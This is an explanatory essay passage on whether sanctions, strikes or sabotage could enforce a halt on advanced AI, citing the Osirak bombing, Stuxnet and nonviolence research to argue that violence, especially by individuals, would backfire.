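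States can coerce one another through sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes. Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine in 2023 that countries enforcing a ban on advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 suggests how this could go wrong. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that it had led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined effort to build a bomb. A strike on a data centre could similarly push AI research into hidden sites, or start a war between nuclear powers. Even a successful strike might only buy time. In a forum discussion called *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, one participant thought it wasn't obvious that the world would be better off ten years later, while another thought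 ten extra years to solve the problem could be decisive.

Prominent advocates of a halt reject violence by individuals. After some readers read the Time essay as endorsing it, Yudkowsky said that he opposed such violence and that it would not work. Only governments acting together can stop AI everywhere, and an attack on one laboratory or researcher leaves the others working. PauseAI, which organises protests for a worldwide pause, commits its volunteers to nonviolence.

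Sabotage has a poor record even when governments carry it out. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges at Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and Iran replaced them. AI companies keep copies of their models and could restart elsewhere after an attack, probably with tighter security and more secrecy.

Violence would also make it harder to win the cooperation a halt requires. Politicians would find it harder to support a treaty if voters associated it with attacks on scientists, and AI researchers would be less willing to discuss their doubts with critics. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Those campaigns mostly aimed to overthrow governments or end occupations, so the figures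 are only a rough guide to a campaign about technology.

The unilateralist's curse is most severe for violence, because so many people are capable of it. If a million people worry about AI, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly deciding that an attack is justified, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will.
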